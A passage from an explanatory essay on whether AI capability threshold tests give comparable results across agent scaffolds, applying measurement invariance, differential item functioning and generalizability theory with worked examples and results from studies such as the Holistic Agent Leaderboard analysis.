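Psychologists who check for measurement invariance usually ask whether people of equal ability tend to get equal scores regardless of their group, such as whether they are men or women. In a threshold test, the models are the test-takers and the scaffolds are the groups. When a scaffold, a prompt or a token limit changes scores, the cutoff becomes misleading if models of equal ability no longer have the same chance of crossing it.

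Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that Mellenbergh introduced in 1989. Let *X* be the score, *θ* the ability that the test should measure, and *H* the scaffold. The test is measurement invariant across a set of scaffolds if

P(*X* | *θ*, *H*) = P(*X* | *θ*)

for every ability and every scaffold in the set. In other words, once an evaluator knows a model's ability, learning which scaffold it ran in gives no further information about its likely score.

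The definition covers the whole distribution of scores. If a model averages 48% in each of two scaffolds, but its runs range from 46% to 50% in one and from 30% to 66% in the other, the test is not invariant.

A finding of invariance also applies only to the groups compared. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, invariance between Claude Code and Codex would not guarantee that two versions of Claude Code give the same results.

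Average scores can differ between scaffolds even if the test is invariant, because one developer may run strong models in its scaffold while another runs weak ones. An evaluator can rule out this explanation by running the same models in both scaffolds. This assumes that ability belongs to the model and so stays the same when the scaffold changes.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists often describe a score with a straight line:

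*X* = *τ*(*H*) + *λ*(*H*) × *θ* + *ε*

The intercept *τ* is the expected score at zero ability, the loading *λ* is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds, and the error *ε* is the variation that ability does not explain. Since a percentage must lie between 0 and 100, the line is only an approximation. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, expect the approximation to be good if the test has many items of well-spread difficulty. The line will fit badly if a model solves nearly all the tasks or nearly none.

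*Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017) describes four levels of invariance. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in every scaffold | How a scaffold could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which abilities each task draws on | Web access turns a test of repairing bugs into one that also tests finding published repairs |
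| Metric | The loadings | A scaffold offers advanced tools that only strong models can use |
| Scalar | The intercepts | A scaffold fixes formatting mistakes that cost every model the same number of points |
| Strict | The error variances | A scaffold crashes at random |

Researchers normally estimate an intercept and a loading for each task. If task scores are linear in the underlying capability and the errors are normally distributed, strict invariance is the same as full measurement invariance.

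### One cutoff in several scaffolds

This invented example treats a whole hacking test as a single task to keep the arithmetic short. A model becomes dangerous at ability 5. Evaluators choose the cutoff using scaffold A, which has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 8. With this scaffold, a model at ability 5 has an expected score of 10 + 8 × 5 = 50, so they set the cutoff at 50. Scaffold B has an intercept of 25 and a loading of 8, and scaffold C has an intercept of −10 and a loading of 12. The negative intercept is not a problem as long as the line fits over the range of abilities that real models have.

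| Ability | Expected score in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 49 | 26 |
| 3.5 | 38 | 53 | 32 |
| 5 (danger begins) | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 7 | 66 | 81 | 74 |

A model of ability 3.5 is well below the danger point, but it crosses the cutoff in B. Any model above ability 3.125 has an expected score over 50 in B, so all models between 3.125 and 5 would cause false alarms.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the evaluators had set the cutoff at 65 using B and then tested models in A, a model would need an ability of almost 6.9 to reach that cutoff. A dangerous model of ability 6 would score 58 and appear safe.

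Scaffolds A and C have different intercepts and loadings, but their lines cross exactly at the danger point. Apart from random error, the evaluators would therefore make the same decision about every model in either scaffold. But a model's measured distance from the cutoff would depend on the scaffold. At ability 3, a model is 16 points short in A and 24 points short in C. Progress from ability 3 to 7 adds 32 points in A and 48 in C, so the same progress looks 50% larger in C.

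Scaffolds need equal error variances as well as equal expected scores. Scaffold D gives the same expected score as A at every ability, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 2 in A. A model of ability 4.5 has an expected score of 46 in both. If errors are normally distributed, it crosses the cutoff by chance in about 2% of runs in A and 31% in D. A dangerous model of ability 5.5, with an expected score of 54, falls below the cutoff at the same rates. Meredith makes the same point about hiring and admissions, where unequal error variances give equally qualified applicants different chances of selection.

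#### A scaffold that reverses two models

In scaffolds A to D, the more capable model always has the higher expected score, but a model-by-scaffold interaction can reverse that order. Let model M have ability 5.5 and model N ability 4.5, so that they score 54 and 46 in A. Scaffold E has the same line as A, except that its tool format suits N, adding 6 points to its score, and suits M poorly, subtracting 6 points. In E, M scores 48 and N scores 52. An evaluator who used E would clear M, the dangerous model, and add safeguards to N.

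The order reverses if the interaction favours the weaker model by more than the loading multiplied by the difference in ability. Here the interaction favours N by 12 points, and the difference in ability is worth only 8. A small interaction can therefore reverse the order of two models with similar ability, but a larger difference takes a larger interaction to reverse.

In small tests, such reversals are hard to distinguish from noise. In the study that included the trade-records test, Zhang and colleagues also ran three models on 15 retail tasks in several scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with a Claude Sonnet model in one scaffold and came last in another. But the Sonnet model solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a rerun with nothing changed, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

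### What each claim needs

An evaluator may not need full invariance, depending on what they want to claim.

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Of two models in the same scaffold, the higher-scoring one is abler | A positive loading and no interaction large enough to reverse them |
| Of two models in different scaffolds, the higher-scoring one is abler | Scalar invariance |
| A 10-point gain means the same improvement in either scaffold | Metric invariance |
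| One cutoff marks the same ability in every scaffold | Equal expected scores at the danger point, which scalar invariance guarantees |
| Scores are equally precise in every scaffold | Strict invariance |

The first requirement is weak because the intercept cancels when both models use the same scaffold. Their expected scores differ by *λ*(*H*) × (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), which has the same sign as the difference in ability whenever the loading is positive. The intercepts don't cancel when the models use different scaffolds, so a less able model can score higher. For example, a model of ability 4 scores 57 in scaffold B, while a model of ability 5 scores 50 in scaffold A.

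Even the weak requirement can fail between real scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 (plausible range 0.004 to 0.58) for the web-browsing tasks.

Measuring gains also requires using the same scaffold throughout. If a developer tests an old model in scaffold A and an equally capable new one in scaffold B, the score rises by 15 points. OpenAI's changes to ExploitBench between system cards create a small risk of this kind of error.

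A single cutoff needs less than scalar invariance, as scaffold C shows, but only if evaluators know exactly where danger begins. If danger actually begins at ability 4, the right cutoff is 42 in A and 38 in C. OpenAI chose three of its four Critical cutoffs in biology partly by asking experts, so the danger point could easily be somewhat higher or lower than estimated. The lines for A and C therefore need to match across the whole plausible range of danger points.

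#### Limits of strict invariance

Even with strict invariance, one cutoff can produce different error rates in different groups. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which every candidate should pass. Candidates one unit above the cutoff fail by chance 16% of the time, and those two units above fail 2% of the time. If 80% of a group are one unit above and 20% are two units above, 13% of the group fail. If the proportions are reversed, 5% fail. Heesen and Romeijn (2023) later corrected and generalised the underlying result in *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited*.

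The same thing could happen to two AI developers with perfectly comparable scaffolds. A developer whose dangerous models are only slightly above the threshold would miss more of them than one whose models are far above it. This difference comes from the models' abilities, so making the scaffolds more invariant would not remove it.

A further difficulty is that the definition starts from a known ability and describes the score, whereas an evaluator knows the score and has to infer the ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that this inference also depends on the average ability *κ* in the group and on the reliability *ω*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects ability:

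expected ability = *κ*(1 − *ω*) + *ω*(*X* − *τ*)/*λ*

In a scaffold with A's line, a score of 58 corresponds to ability 6 if there is no error. If the models in that scaffold average ability 4, the expected ability of a model with this score is 5.8 when the reliability is 0.9 and 5.0 when it is 0.5. The less reliable the score, the closer the estimate is to the group average.

That average may be a poor guide for a new frontier model. Evaluators test the model because it may be much more capable than its predecessors, and an estimate that relies on them could hide the difference. Sočan finds that the problem is small when reliability is high, so averaging several runs is a better remedy than using the group average.

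### How many decisions does a failure change?

Meredith calls invariance an idealisation that nobody can conclusively establish in practice. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites critics who reject strict invariance as a requirement for comparing cultures, and notes that an established index of human values does not meet it either. A small failure of invariance may be harmless. Its importance for a threshold test depends on how many models it puts on the wrong side of the cutoff.

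Millsap and Kwok proposed a way to calculate this in 2004. Lai and colleagues, who include Kwok, explain it and provide software for it. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the intercepts, loadings and error variances in each group, along with the distribution of ability.
2. Calculate how often the test selects people who are truly above the desired level (its sensitivity) and how often it rejects people who are below it (its specificity).
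3. Repeat the calculation with parameters that are equal across groups, and compare the results.

Their invented example is a four-item test that selects the top 25% of two equally large groups. Under strict invariance, the test selects 63.8% of the qualified people in the lower-scoring group. This share, the test's sensitivity, hardly changes when three of the four intercepts differ between the groups (62.7%), because the biases roughly cancel. It falls to 52.9% in another version, where the lower-scoring group also has lower loadings on two items and an even lower intercept on one.

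They also apply the method to four questions about positive feelings from a depression questionnaire, using published estimates for older people in China and the Netherlands. One question had a much lower intercept in the Dutch group. With a cutoff of 8, the test would identify 45.6% of the Dutch people who truly lacked positive feelings, compared with 60.9% if the test were invariant. Lai and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but it shows that one biased question in four can make a test miss many more cases.

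In AI evaluations, sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that evaluators catch. Biases may cancel here too, since a scaffold can help with some tasks and hinder others. The total score could then be close to invariant even if many tasks are not. But small biases in the same direction could also add up over many tasks to a large bias in the total score. According to Lai and Zhang (2021), reporting the difference in loadings alone does not show whether selection has become less effective. The effect also depends on the cutoff, so evaluators need to calculate it at the cutoff they use.

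The method is harder to apply to models than to people because it requires a distribution of ability, and too few frontier models are near any danger point to estimate one well. Evaluators can still try several plausible distributions and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Are scaffolds groups at all?

One objection is that invariance was designed for populations, whereas a scaffold is a condition the evaluator chooses. An evaluator can run any model in another scaffold but cannot change a person's native language for an exam.

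The definition does not depend on this distinction. Meredith writes that the precise nature of the grouping variable is immaterial, and Wu, Li and Zumbo's advice on invariance covers groups defined by an intervention and the same respondents at different times. Exams raise the same issue when students can take them on paper or on a computer. A student who types slowly may score lower on the computer without knowing less, and a college that uses one pass mark for both versions needs to know whether this happens.

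Exam accommodations also show which changes in conditions are legitimate. Extra time can remove an obstacle for a student with dyslexia, but a spellchecker in a spelling test would do the student's work. Similarly, letting a model retry after a malformed tool call can remove an obstacle, but a scaffold that supplies a finished attack would do the model's work.

Studies of language models have already treated test conditions as groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, gave 102 models the same mathematics questions in 11 languages. The ranking of questions by difficulty agreed moderately across languages, at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was only 0.19 on how sharply each question separated strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to the loading. Translation therefore changed more than the test's overall difficulty.

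The objection is right that conditions give evaluators more options. They can run each model in every scaffold, or avoid comparing across scaffolds by using one for all models. But using a single scaffold only makes the evaluator's own scores comparable. The same cutoff might still correspond to a different level of ability in the scaffold an attacker uses.

### Is there one ability to measure?

The equations assume that *θ* exists, but it may not. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares using human psychological tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. The paper also criticises average scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that is good at law can get a higher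 average than one that is much better at chemistry, and there is no obvious reason why law should count for more.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that models' sensitivity to prompts and context makes it harder to assume that they have stable traits. If rewording a question changes a model's answer, it may be misleading to attribute both answers to one fixed ability.

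Both papers are largely about human traits such as personality and intelligence. Hacking is easier than these traits to define without assumptions about a model's inner nature, because evaluators can check whether a system broke into a computer. But a hacking score can combine several abilities, and the scaffold may then determine how much each one counts.

For example, a test might draw on the ability to find flaws, *f*, and the ability to write attacks, *w*. In one scaffold the expected score is 5*f* + 5*w*. Another scaffold writes much of the attack code itself, so the expected score there is 8*f* + 2*w*. A model with *f* = 8 and *w* = 2 scores 50 in the first scaffold and 68 in the second, while a model with *f* = 2 and *w* = 8 scores 50 and 32. No single value of *θ* can account for both models' scores in both scaffolds. The apparent model-by-scaffold interaction arises because the equation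 leaves out a second ability.

Meredith suspects that abilities irrelevant to a test's purpose cause much of the apparent bias in psychological tests. If a threshold test also measures an irrelevant ability, such as skill with an unusual editing format, evaluators should change the scaffold so that the test depends on it less. If both abilities matter for the danger, evaluators should measure each one separately. A real attack may need both, so a high score on one should not make up for a very low score on the other.

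Invariance can hold without a single general ability, because Meredith's definition allows *θ* to be a list of several abilities. But the lack of a general ability undermines using a single cutoff on a combined score, at least when models have very different strengths.

### Is a scaffold effect bias or signal?

The most important objection for safety policy is that a test isn't flawed just because scaffolds change its scores. If the danger comes from a system, a better scaffold makes the system more dangerous, and the higher score is correct. Adjusting the score to remove the scaffold's effect would discard useful information.

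Zhang and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro and observed that people interpret a single published score in several incompatible ways. People treat it as a property of the model when they compare models, and as a property of the agent when they decide about deployment. A 55.4% score in Claude Code may overestimate how well the model does elsewhere but accurately estimate how well it does in Claude Code.

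In the example with scaffolds A and B, a model of ability 3.5 scores 38 in A and 53 in B. On one interpretation, B has a higher intercept and causes a false alarm. On the other, both scaffolds have the same intercept and loading, but B raises the system's ability to 5.375, which is above the danger point. Both interpretations predict the same score, since 10 + 8 × 5.375 is also 53. Running more models on the same test would not distinguish them, because B adds 15 points at every level of ability on either interpretation. Meredith notes a similar problem in psychology, where a constant bias may be impossible to distinguish from a real difference between groups.

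Evidence from outside the test can show whether B's higher score is signal or bias. If B scores higher because it gives the model a better tool for analysing software, the gain is signal, and the system should also do better against real targets. The gain is bias if it comes from a grader that accepts incomplete attacks, in which case it will disappear in a real attempt.

The answer also depends on the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's original Critical threshold for cybersecurity mentioned a "tool-augmented model", so the effect of realistic tools belongs in the score. But OpenAI's decision to give dots the same ratings as Astra is justified only by some form of invariance, or at least by evidence that the new scaffold does not raise capability past the next threshold.

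If every scaffold effect is treated as signal, each score describes only one system, and a new scaffold requires a new test. Some invariance is still needed within that system, because a change of grader or a bug in the test environment can change the score without changing what an attacker could do.

### Separate cutoffs and equated scores

If a test is not invariant, evaluators can give each scaffold its own cutoff. If danger begins at ability 5, the cutoff in scaffold *H* is *τ*(*H*) + 5*λ*(*H*), which is 50 in A, 65 in B and 50 in C. Many people consider it unfair for employers or colleges to use different cutoffs for different groups of people, and it may be illegal, but these objections don't apply to scaffolds.

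Separate cutoffs can also allow for differences in error. Suppose the evaluators want to miss only about 2% of models at ability 5. They need to set the cutoff two standard deviations below the expected score of 50, at 46 in A and 34 in D, where scores vary more. But a harmless model of ability 3 would then cross the cutoff in D half the time. More runs per model would reduce the error and allow a higher cutoff.

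The alternative is to convert the scores and keep one cutoff. This is called equating. A score *x* from scaffold *H* becomes

*τ*(A) + (*λ*(A)/*λ*(*H*)) × (*x* − *τ*(*H*))

on A's scale. For B, this means subtracting 15 points. For C, it turns 26 into 34 and 74 into 66, which are the scores in A at abilities 3 and 7. Equating can thus repair differences in both intercepts and loadings, as long as the scaffolds measure the same ability. It does not make an erratic scaffold more precise.

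To convert scores between two scaffolds, evaluators need something the scaffolds have in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separate sets of questions by comparing how the same models do on each, much as an exam board might give two exams to the same students. An evaluator could likewise run a group of older models in both scaffolds A and B and use their scores to convert a new model's result. This method is less reliable across scaffolds than across sets of questions, because a new scaffold may change what the older models can do.

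Comparing two versions of a test also requires enough models with results on both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared two versions of METR's time-horizon test using the seven models they had in common. Doubling the time horizon on the old version corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one, so shifting scores by a constant on the logarithmic scale would not have been enough to convert between them. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models in common, or 23 for another pair of benchmarks. Choosing models across the whole range of scores could change those numbers considerably.

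A 10% error in a loading does little harm near the abilities of the models used for the conversion, but a cutoff for a new danger usually lies above those abilities. Suppose the evaluators match two scaffolds correctly at ability 2 but use a loading of 8 where the true one is 8.8. At ability 5, the expected score they calculate is 2.4 points too low.

Tasks can also provide the link. To compare each language with English, Dhar and colleagues used as a fixed reference the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. This method can reveal questions that became unusually hard in one language, but it cannot show whether a language made every question harder or made every model less able. With scaffolds, it would miss a bias that affects all tasks equally.

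Neither separate cutoffs nor equating works when interactions are large. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, assumes that the expected score on each benchmark rises with a shared ability, so all benchmarks rank the models in the same order, apart from an optional correction for exceptions. Models M and N violate this assumption because M scores higher in A (54 to 46) and N scores higher in E (52 to 48). A conversion from E to A would have to turn the higher score into the lower one. A separate cutoff for E also fails, because N reaches any cutoff that M reaches. The evaluator would have to test each model in every scaffold that matters for the decision.

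## How can invariance across scaffolds be tested, and what have tests found?

Evaluators could test fewer combinations of model and scaffold if they knew which scaffolds give comparable results. Two methods from educational testing can help them find out. They can use tests for differential item functioning to look for tasks that one scaffold makes unusually easy or hard, and generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions.

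### Is a task easier in one scaffold?

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. A common way to look for it is logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers proposed for this purpose in 1990. For a single task, let *p* be the chance of passing and *θ* the model's ability, and let *G* be 0 in scaffold A and 1 in scaffold B:

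ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*θ* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*θG*

The left side is the log-odds of passing, which is 0 when the chance is 50% and 1 when it is about 73%. If *b*₂ and *b*₃ are both zero, models of equal ability have the same chance of passing under either scaffold. If only *b*₂ differs from zero, B shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, and the DIF is uniform. If *b*₃ differs from zero, the shift depends on ability, and the DIF is non-uniform.

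This invented example sets *b*₀ to 0 and *b*₁ to 1.

| Ability | Chance in A | In B, uniform DIF (*b*₂ = 1, *b*₃ = 0) | In B, non-uniform DIF (*b*₂ = 0, *b*₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |

In the last column, scaffold B raises the stronger model's pass rate by 15 points and lowers the weaker model's by the same amount. An evaluator who compared only average pass rates would see no difference between the scaffolds.

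The regression needs an estimate of ability. Exam boards usually match students on their total score, or on a set of questions they believe are fair to both groups. Both methods can miss an effect common to all questions. AI evaluators can detect such an effect by running the same models in both scaffolds and treating each model's ability as fixed. They still need outside evidence to tell bias from a real gain.

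Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. With 500 tasks and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 would appear to show DIF by chance. In their study of translated questions, Dhar and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged questions to 5%. They traced much of the instability to particular questions. Among 250 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of a problem's difficulty rank across languages ranged from 3 to 92 places. If scaffold effects are similarly concentrated, evaluators could fix or drop a few tasks and keep the rest of the test.

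Ordinary leaderboards are poorly suited to this analysis. *CurveShift* (2026) looks for DIF between older and newer models by testing whether newer ones improved more on hard tasks than their general ability would predict. It estimates ability from the easy and medium tasks, holds that estimate fixed, and measures any extra gain on the hard ones. On agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, newer models also tend to run in newer scaffolds, so the extra gain could come from either the model or the scaffold.

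#### Prompts as groups

Most methods for detecting DIF compare only a few groups, such as men and women. A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, extends the approach to thousands of groups. Each group is a prompt configuration, and the configurations differ in features such as the order and formatting of the answer options. The dissertation analyzes responses from five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations. A method called PrismEval separates the average effect of each prompt feature from the remaining shifts in the difficulty of particular tasks.

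Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks also became easier or harder for reasons the prompt features did not explain, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. The dissertation notes that a prompt can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is, whereas a student's sex or nationality is not supposed to do either. This complication also applies to scaffolds.

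The analysis works at this scale because multiple-choice answers take little compute to collect. Nobody has thousands of scaffolds to compare, but evaluators could similarly describe each scaffold by its features, such as whether it retries failed tool calls or shortens long histories. To separate the effects of those features, they would need many more scaffolds than the two or three in a typical study.

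### How much of the variation belongs to the model?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats every condition of a test as a possible source of variation in scores. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the question and the marker, and some markers may be harsher on some students than on others. Similarly, an AI system's score depends on the model, the task and the scaffold.

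Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models and averages each model's results over *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is

*V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_IM/*n*ᵢ + *V*_MA/*n*ₐ + *V*_e/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ))

*V*_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *V*_IM is the variance due to models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and *V*_MA is the variance due to the model-by-scaffold interaction. *V*_e is the remaining variance, including differences between reruns. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the average scores the models would get over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

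The next table uses the invented values *V*_M = 1, *V*_IM = 1, *V*_MA = 0.5 and *V*_e = 3.29. The last value is π²/3, the variance that a logistic model assigns to a single pass or fail.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.87 |

With one scaffold, using ten times as many tasks raises reliability by almost nothing, because extra tasks do not reduce the interaction term. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability could not exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67. Spreading the original 100 runs over four scaffolds raises reliability to 0.83. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, an evaluator with a reliability of 0.65 would rank about 80% of pairs of models correctly, and one with a reliability of 0.87 would rank about 88% correctly.

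#### Why a cutoff needs a stricter coefficient

The ranking formula leaves out effects that are the same for every model, which do not change the ranking but can push a harmless model over a cutoff. For decisions based on a cutoff, the formula must therefore also include the variance between tasks (*V*_I), between scaffolds (*V*_A), and from scaffolds that make particular tasks easier or harder for all models (*V*_IA):

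Φ = *V*_M / (*V*_M + (*V*_I + *V*_IM)/*n*ᵢ + (*V*_A + *V*_MA)/*n*ₐ + (*V*_IA + *V*_e)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ))

Psychometricians call Φ the index of dependability, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking. Adding the invented values *V*_I = 4, *V*_A = 0.5 and *V*_IA = 1 to the example gives a Φ of 0.48 for one scaffold and 100 tasks, compared with 0.65 for ranking. With four scaffolds, Φ is 0.76, compared with 0.87 for ranking.

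Which terms count as error depends on the claim. If evaluators set the cutoff in one scaffold and always test in that scaffold with the same tasks, the common task and scaffold effects stay constant, so they don't add error to comparisons with the cutoff. They do matter when another team uses a different scaffold, or when the claim covers any scaffold an attacker might choose.

The claim also applies only to the kinds of scaffold in the sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies the same theory to prompts, treats three families of prompt as a sample of commonly used strategies. Three simple command-line scaffolds could similarly represent other simple scaffolds, but probably not one that coordinates 64 subagents for two days.

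Brennan and Kane proposed a version of Φ for a fixed cut score in 1977. If *μ* is the average score of the models, *λ* is the cutoff and *V*_Δ is the total error variance in the denominator of Φ, their index is

Φ(*λ*) = (*V*_M + (*μ* − *λ*)²) / (*V*_M + (*μ* − *λ*)² + *V*_Δ)

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the models' true scores and 8 points for the errors, and the cutoff is 50%. If the models average 50%, the index is 100/(100 + 64), or 0.61. If they average 30%, it rises to 500/564, or 0.89, because most models are then so far below the cutoff that an error of a few points wouldn't move them across it.

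A high index for the whole group can be misleading in a threshold decision. The decision usually concerns the newest model, which may be much closer to the cutoff than the rest. Its chance of crossing the cutoff by error is the same whether the other models average 50% or 30%. Evaluators should therefore report the chance of a wrong decision about that model alongside the group index.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows

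*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applies generalizability theory to real test results. Its main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton University. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Most of the nine benchmarks have a general scaffold and at least one built for that benchmark.

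The last three columns give the reliability of rankings, and the final one assumes an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
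| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks rank systems, meaning models combined with scaffolds, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but the same data rank models with a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. The difference arises because a model's advantage in a particular scaffold is part of what the evaluator wants to measure when ranking systems, but is error when ranking models. A leaderboard can therefore be reliable for a developer choosing a product but a poor guide for comparing the underlying models.

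Even unlimited tasks would not close the gap. They would add at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks. Adding scaffolds would help more. On GAIA, the ceiling of 0.325 implies that the interaction term is about twice *V*_M. Doubling the number of scaffolds would halve that term and raise the ceiling to about 0.49, provided the new scaffolds resembled the old ones.

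Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking when the same models attempt the same tasks:

(*V*_M + *V*_IM/*n*ᵢ) / (*V*_M + *V*_IM/*n*ᵢ + *V*_MA + *V*_e/*n*ᵢ)

For the invented variances and 100 tasks, the agreement is 0.65. The HAL agreement figures given earlier use the same measure and range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Even the 0.85 is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.63 to 0.95.

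HAL also gives some evidence that scaffolds affect which tasks a system solves. There is an 84% probability that the variation tied to particular tasks is larger between scaffolds than between models. However, Liu and Han found little sign that one coding scaffold reliably wins on particular tasks. The type of scaffold may explain the difference, since HAL often compares a general scaffold with one tailored to the benchmark, whereas Liu and Han compared three general-purpose coding scaffolds.

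Some of the figures for models rest on very little evidence. USACO has 13 models but only 14 systems, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini only two did. The estimates of the interaction there depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. Reliability can also be low because the models are very similar, which makes *V*_M small however good the test is.

Combining benchmarks helps rank models on agent tasks in general. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. But a threshold for cyberattacks concerns one kind of ability, and an evaluator would learn little about it from results on airline customer service. Combining several different hacking benchmarks would be more useful.

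#### Absolute scores

An appendix to the study estimates Φ, the reliability of absolute scores. Φ is lower than the ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stays near zero even with more tasks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the HAL benchmarks have too little signal for reliable absolute scores, which a test with a cutoff needs.

The near-zero values are probably too pessimistic. Φ was calculated with a Bayesian linear model that attributes 47% of the variance on GAIA to differences between scaffolds, whereas a conventional linear model of the same data attributes 4%. The estimates differ so much because GAIA has only two scaffolds, and a single difference is weak evidence of how much scaffolds vary in general.

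The conclusion still holds. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the Bayesian variance estimates imply a Φ of about 0.04 for GAIA and 0.16 for CORE-Bench Hard, while the conventional estimates imply 0.23 and 0.49. Even at the highest of these values, at least half of the variation in measured scores would be error.

### Rankings that carry over and scores that do not

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings are stable across scaffolds, which seems to contradict the low figures for models. Ndzomga tested whether evaluators could save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. The study used seven of the HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark with 101 systems in 23 scaffolds.

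In the most relevant analysis, Ndzomga set aside all the systems that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks using the other systems, and predicted the full results of the systems set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted ranking put 90% of pairs of systems in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.92). The predicted scores were less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every system. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, *R*² fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

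The two studies do not conflict, because Ndzomga ranked whole systems, each a model with its scaffold. The prediction also uses the new system's own results on some of the tasks, so it already reflects the scaffold's effect. A high rank correlation shows that half of a benchmark's tasks are enough to rank such systems, but not that a model would keep its rank in a different scaffold.

The finding about scores supports caution with cutoffs, although scaffolds may not be the only cause of the fall in *R*². When Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the systems instead of a whole scaffold, *R*² fell further, to 0.54. Ndzomga advises against using the reduced tests for claims about absolute capability.

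*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that results carry over between scaffolds. They gave each model and each scaffold its own ability parameter and added the two, with no interaction term. The log-odds that model *m* in scaffold *s* succeeds on a task of difficulty *β* are *θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*. They then predicted results for combinations of model and scaffold left out of the data.

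They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only task difficulty and 0.949 for a method given all the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding scores were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. Simple addition therefore achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over the baseline on both benchmarks.

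This suggests that interactions matter little for predicting which tasks a system will solve. It gives less reason for confidence in predictions of a system's overall ability. Ge and colleagues' predictions for new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, made before seeing any of their results, were off by an average of 0.79 on the log-odds scale. For a task with a 50% chance of success, an error of that size would put the prediction at 69% or 31%. They also warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

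### Showing that two scaffolds are equivalent

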